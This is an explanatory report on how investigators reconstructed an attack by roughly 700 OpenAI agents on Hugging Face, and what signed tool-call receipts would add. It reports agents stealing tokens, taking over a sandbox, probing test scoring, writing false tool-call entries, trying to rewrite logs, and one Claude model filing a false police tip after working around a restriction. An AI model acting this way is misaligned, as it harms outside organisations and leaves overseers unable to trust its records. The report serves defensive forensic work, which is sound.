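Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The company worked roughly as follows:

1. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox, a rented test machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base.
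2. It decoded most of the encrypted material in those logs with the help of an AI model.
3. It matched the log entries to the commands that the agents had run and the test answers that they had submitted.
4. It compared these with its own platform logs, especially those from the servers that process datasets.

The comparison matters because the agents had full control of the outside sandbox and could have changed its logs. Those logs might also include commands that never reached Hugging Face. In the platform logs, a request made with a stolen token appears under the token owner's name. An action that appears in both sets of logs is much better established than one that appears in only one.

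The total is a minimum because it covers only what the company could recover. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected how long it said the intrusion had lasted. The recovered campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents spent the first two on other organisations' systems and entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. A company that confused the two periods might search the wrong days of its own logs.

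Outside parties had collected evidence too. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files that a threat-monitoring service retrieved from two public repositories where agents had stored their tools and results. The service recorded the upload times itself, so the agents could not have altered them. The times cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but the agents were extending their access during that period. Investigators could use the times to follow parts of that expansion command by command.

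A larger collection appeared on 25 September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that researchers decoded more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads from public web links the agents had created. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and said it already had the payloads. However, it had not known about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months and contained some of the company's credentials, which it had already revoked.

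The two totals measure different things, because an agent may have stored the same script several times or never run it, so the larger number doesn't mean that Hugging Face missed most of the attack. The match is a useful check on Hugging Face's reconstruction because the researchers started from evidence that the company hadn't used.

### Transcripts from inside OpenAI

Hugging Face could see what reached its systems, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which include each model's written reasoning and tool calls. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the transcripts at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings for 26 June to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents'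 message board.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except in places the report marks.

Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but METR found from the transcripts that roughly 700 agents had taken part. The agents shared stolen tokens and the same outside sandbox, so Hugging Face probably had difficulty telling them apart.

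Hugging Face also believed the aim was to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many already thought their own tasks were impossible. OpenAI's report of the same day still describes an attempt to get the solutions. The same actions fit both explanations, so no one could tell from a log of actions alone which was correct.

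METR's access grew over three visits:

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Signs of particular steps in the intrusion | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A search for any agent that had used the message board, added to the earlier set | Just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

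A simple test exposed the gap in the August set. METR searched its transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI later found six of the 15 in a more thorough search. Its own larger test led to the 30% estimate.

METR repeated the test on the final set with 100 random messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a likely agent, and could not place one. METR concludes from this that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because if agents outside the set had written 4.7% of the messages, a sample of 100 would still contain one or none of theirs about 5% of the time.

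The test also can't detect an agent that never used the board, because OpenAI had searched for agents that did and METR drew its sample from the same place. Some agents communicated elsewhere, although METR believes this was a small minority of the traffic.

Even for agents in the set, some transcripts stopped early, and others lost recent activity when the agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) reverted to an earlier state. One agent found messages it had written on the board that were missing from its restored history. Asking an agent what it did is therefore a poor substitute for an outside record, even if the agent answers honestly.

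### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps in the time available. METR estimated them from tool replies that happened to include the current time, assuming that the entries between two such replies were evenly spaced.

Suppose the refund agent's transcript shows 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 140. This method puts entry 120 at 14:05. If entry 101 was a tool call that took eight minutes, the true time of entry 120 was about 14:09. A four-minute error may not matter for the history of a campaign that lasted several days, but it could make a refund issued after a key theft appear to come before it.

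METR checked the method in two ways. First, it hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Second, it asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's figures were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions that had a known time in the transcript, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between known times.

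The first check probably overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and most of the hidden ones were therefore close to a known one. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and METR expects some others to be wrong by hours, either where known times are scarce or near the start or end of a transcript.

Errors of this size can change who appears to have acted first. METR's software flagged one event that seemed to predate the message board, and METR concluded that the event's position, time or classification was probably wrong. A tool's reply could also contain a false time. METR discarded times that didn't fit the transcript's order or fell outside its start and end, which would catch a time that was far off but not one that was off by a few minutes.

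### False entries in the transcripts

METR found entries that gave a false account of a tool call or its result in at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the false entries it identified were small, easily recognised tests, but its software had missed some known cases, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Whether this conflicts with METR's finding depends on which logs those are:

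- **Changes to existing entries.** The two reports agree. METR saw agents try to rewrite their history but found no case in which they succeeded during the period it studied.
- **The graders.** There is probably no conflict here either. METR understands that OpenAI's scoring for this test didn't involve reading transcripts, so a false entry could not have changed a score.
- **The monitors.** If they read the same transcripts that METR received, the statements conflict, because those transcripts contained false entries. If they read a separate record that the agents couldn't influence, both statements can be true. Neither report says which is the case.

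OpenAI may also mean only that nobody altered the logs after the system wrote them. An unaltered log can still be wrong if it records a false result that the agent's environment supplied. OpenAI's statement is therefore not a reason to accept every tool call in the transcripts as accurate.

Agents might also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had regained administrator access to the server on 19 July. METR saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, and thinks it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in a way that matters. But it had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

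### AI models as analysts

Both investigations relied on AI models because there was too much material for people to read in the time available. Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. The analysis had to separate real damage from decoys, but Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for that or for any other part of the work.

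METR ran into similar filters at first when using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI then gave it access without them. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with its providers, and it advises other companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. The advice is sound, since an investigator may not have days to negotiate access while an attacker is still active.

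GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to analyse the transcripts, was also one of the two models behind the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to spell out that an agent's proposed code change was malicious and its description misleading. It also made more ordinary errors, such as leaving out a large amount of data in one analysis and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts in another. METR did not catch some of these errors for a while, and it could not rule out deliberate deception.

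Using a model from a different developer would reduce the risk of shared biases, but not of ordinary mistakes. It is safer for the shop to have the model cite particular records. If it cites records showing that the refund agent paid order 4512 twice, a person can look up both payments. Claims that something never happened are harder to check, so the shop should test them with samples, as METR did with its 100 messages.

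### Keys that the agents trusted on first sight

Attribution became a problem for the agents too. Any agent could post to the message board under any name, and early on 13 July one reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Another agent then posted a public key and began signing its messages. METR counted 429 signed messages, all sent by the end of that day, and at least 19 agents that had posted public keys by then. The signed messages made up less than 1% of the board's roughly 63,000 readable messages over the whole period.

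The scheme used Ed25519, the same kind of signature as many action receipts, and worked as follows:

1. An agent posted a public key beside its chosen name.
2. It added a signature to each later message that it wanted others to trust, such as an instruction to pause or go ahead.
3. Other agents could check the signature with the posted key.

Nothing outside the board linked a key to an agent, so the others had to accept the first key they saw under a name, which engineers call trust on first use. This method can show that the same key signed two messages, but not that the first message came from the right agent. An impostor who posted a key first would therefore have passed every later check. An auditor who accepts a key enclosed with a receipt takes the same risk.

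The agents' scheme had other weaknesses. METR found a case in which an agent seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature. The basic format was also only the text followed by a signature, so unless the text included a time or a one-time value, another agent could have copied a signed instruction to go ahead and reposted it later.

The signatures still have some use for investigators. Someone with administrator access to the server could have deleted a signed message, but could not have changed its wording without the agent's private key.

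### What signed receipts would have changed

Signed receipts would have avoided much of METR's work. Suppose that OpenAI's executor, the part of the runtime that carries out tool calls, had signed a receipt for each call and sent it at once to a witnessed log outside the agents' reach, with a timestamp from an outside clock. The July evidence would have improved in some respects and not in others:

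| Gap in the July evidence | What the receipts would have added | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | A time for each call | Short delays between the call and the timestamp |
| Activity lost when a container went back to an earlier state | A record that survived elsewhere | The model's reasoning, unless the receipt covered it |
| A set of transcripts that the company under review had chosen | A complete count of recorded calls to check the set against | Actions that bypassed the executor |
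| A message board that agents might have altered | Hashes of the messages as the agents posted them | The wording of deleted messages, if the log stored only hashes |
| False entries for tool calls | An accurate record, if the executor was sound | False receipts, if the agent controlled the executor |
| Many agents behind one login | The agent run that made each call, if the executor recorded it | No way to separate the agents in other services' records |
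| Disagreement about motive | Nothing | The disagreement |

A compromised executor is the most serious of the remaining problems. If the intruder controlled the shop's executor on Saturday, the receipt that recorded a $180 refund as an order lookup would pass every check, because signatures, hash chains, witnesses and timestamps don't test whether a record is true. The shop should take this possibility seriously, because METR found false entries showing that agents can already make the record of a tool call differ from the call itself.

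The payments service's own record would expose the lie only if the intruder didn't also control that service. In July, agents gained administrator access to the package server and ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Signed receipts from those machines after the takeover would also have been doubtful, unless a separate machine held the signing key, ran the signing program and observed the calls directly.

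Some receipts would also have failed to show which agent acted. Before 5 July, many of OpenAI's agents shared one login for the package server, so a receipt from that server could have identified only the login. The later message channel required no login, so a receipt for one of its messages could not have identified a verified agent. OpenAI's executor could have recorded which agent made each call, because it would have handled each agent's calls separately.

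Stolen user tokens would have caused a similar problem at Hugging Face, because its receipts for requests made with those tokens would have listed the tokens' owners. Investigators would still have needed OpenAI's records to connect the requests to particular agents.

### Records that nobody examined in time

Even an accurate and complete record helps only if someone looks at it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

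In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A signed receipt would have recorded the submission accurately at the time, but it would have shortened the delay only if it had prompted someone to check. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

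OpenAI says its current monitoring, which uses AI to read its models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but it suggests that the evidence needed for an earlier response existed at the time.

Reading a random sample of records is a weak way to find rare problems. If the shop's agents make 1,000 refunds a day and ten of them are fraudulent, a person who checks 20 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing one or more. If only one is fraudulent, the chance is 2%. A program could instead compare all 1,000 refunds with the receipts and the complaints customers sent, and pass every mismatch to a person the same day. It would have to get the complaints from the mail server, because an intruder on the agent's host could have invented complaints too.
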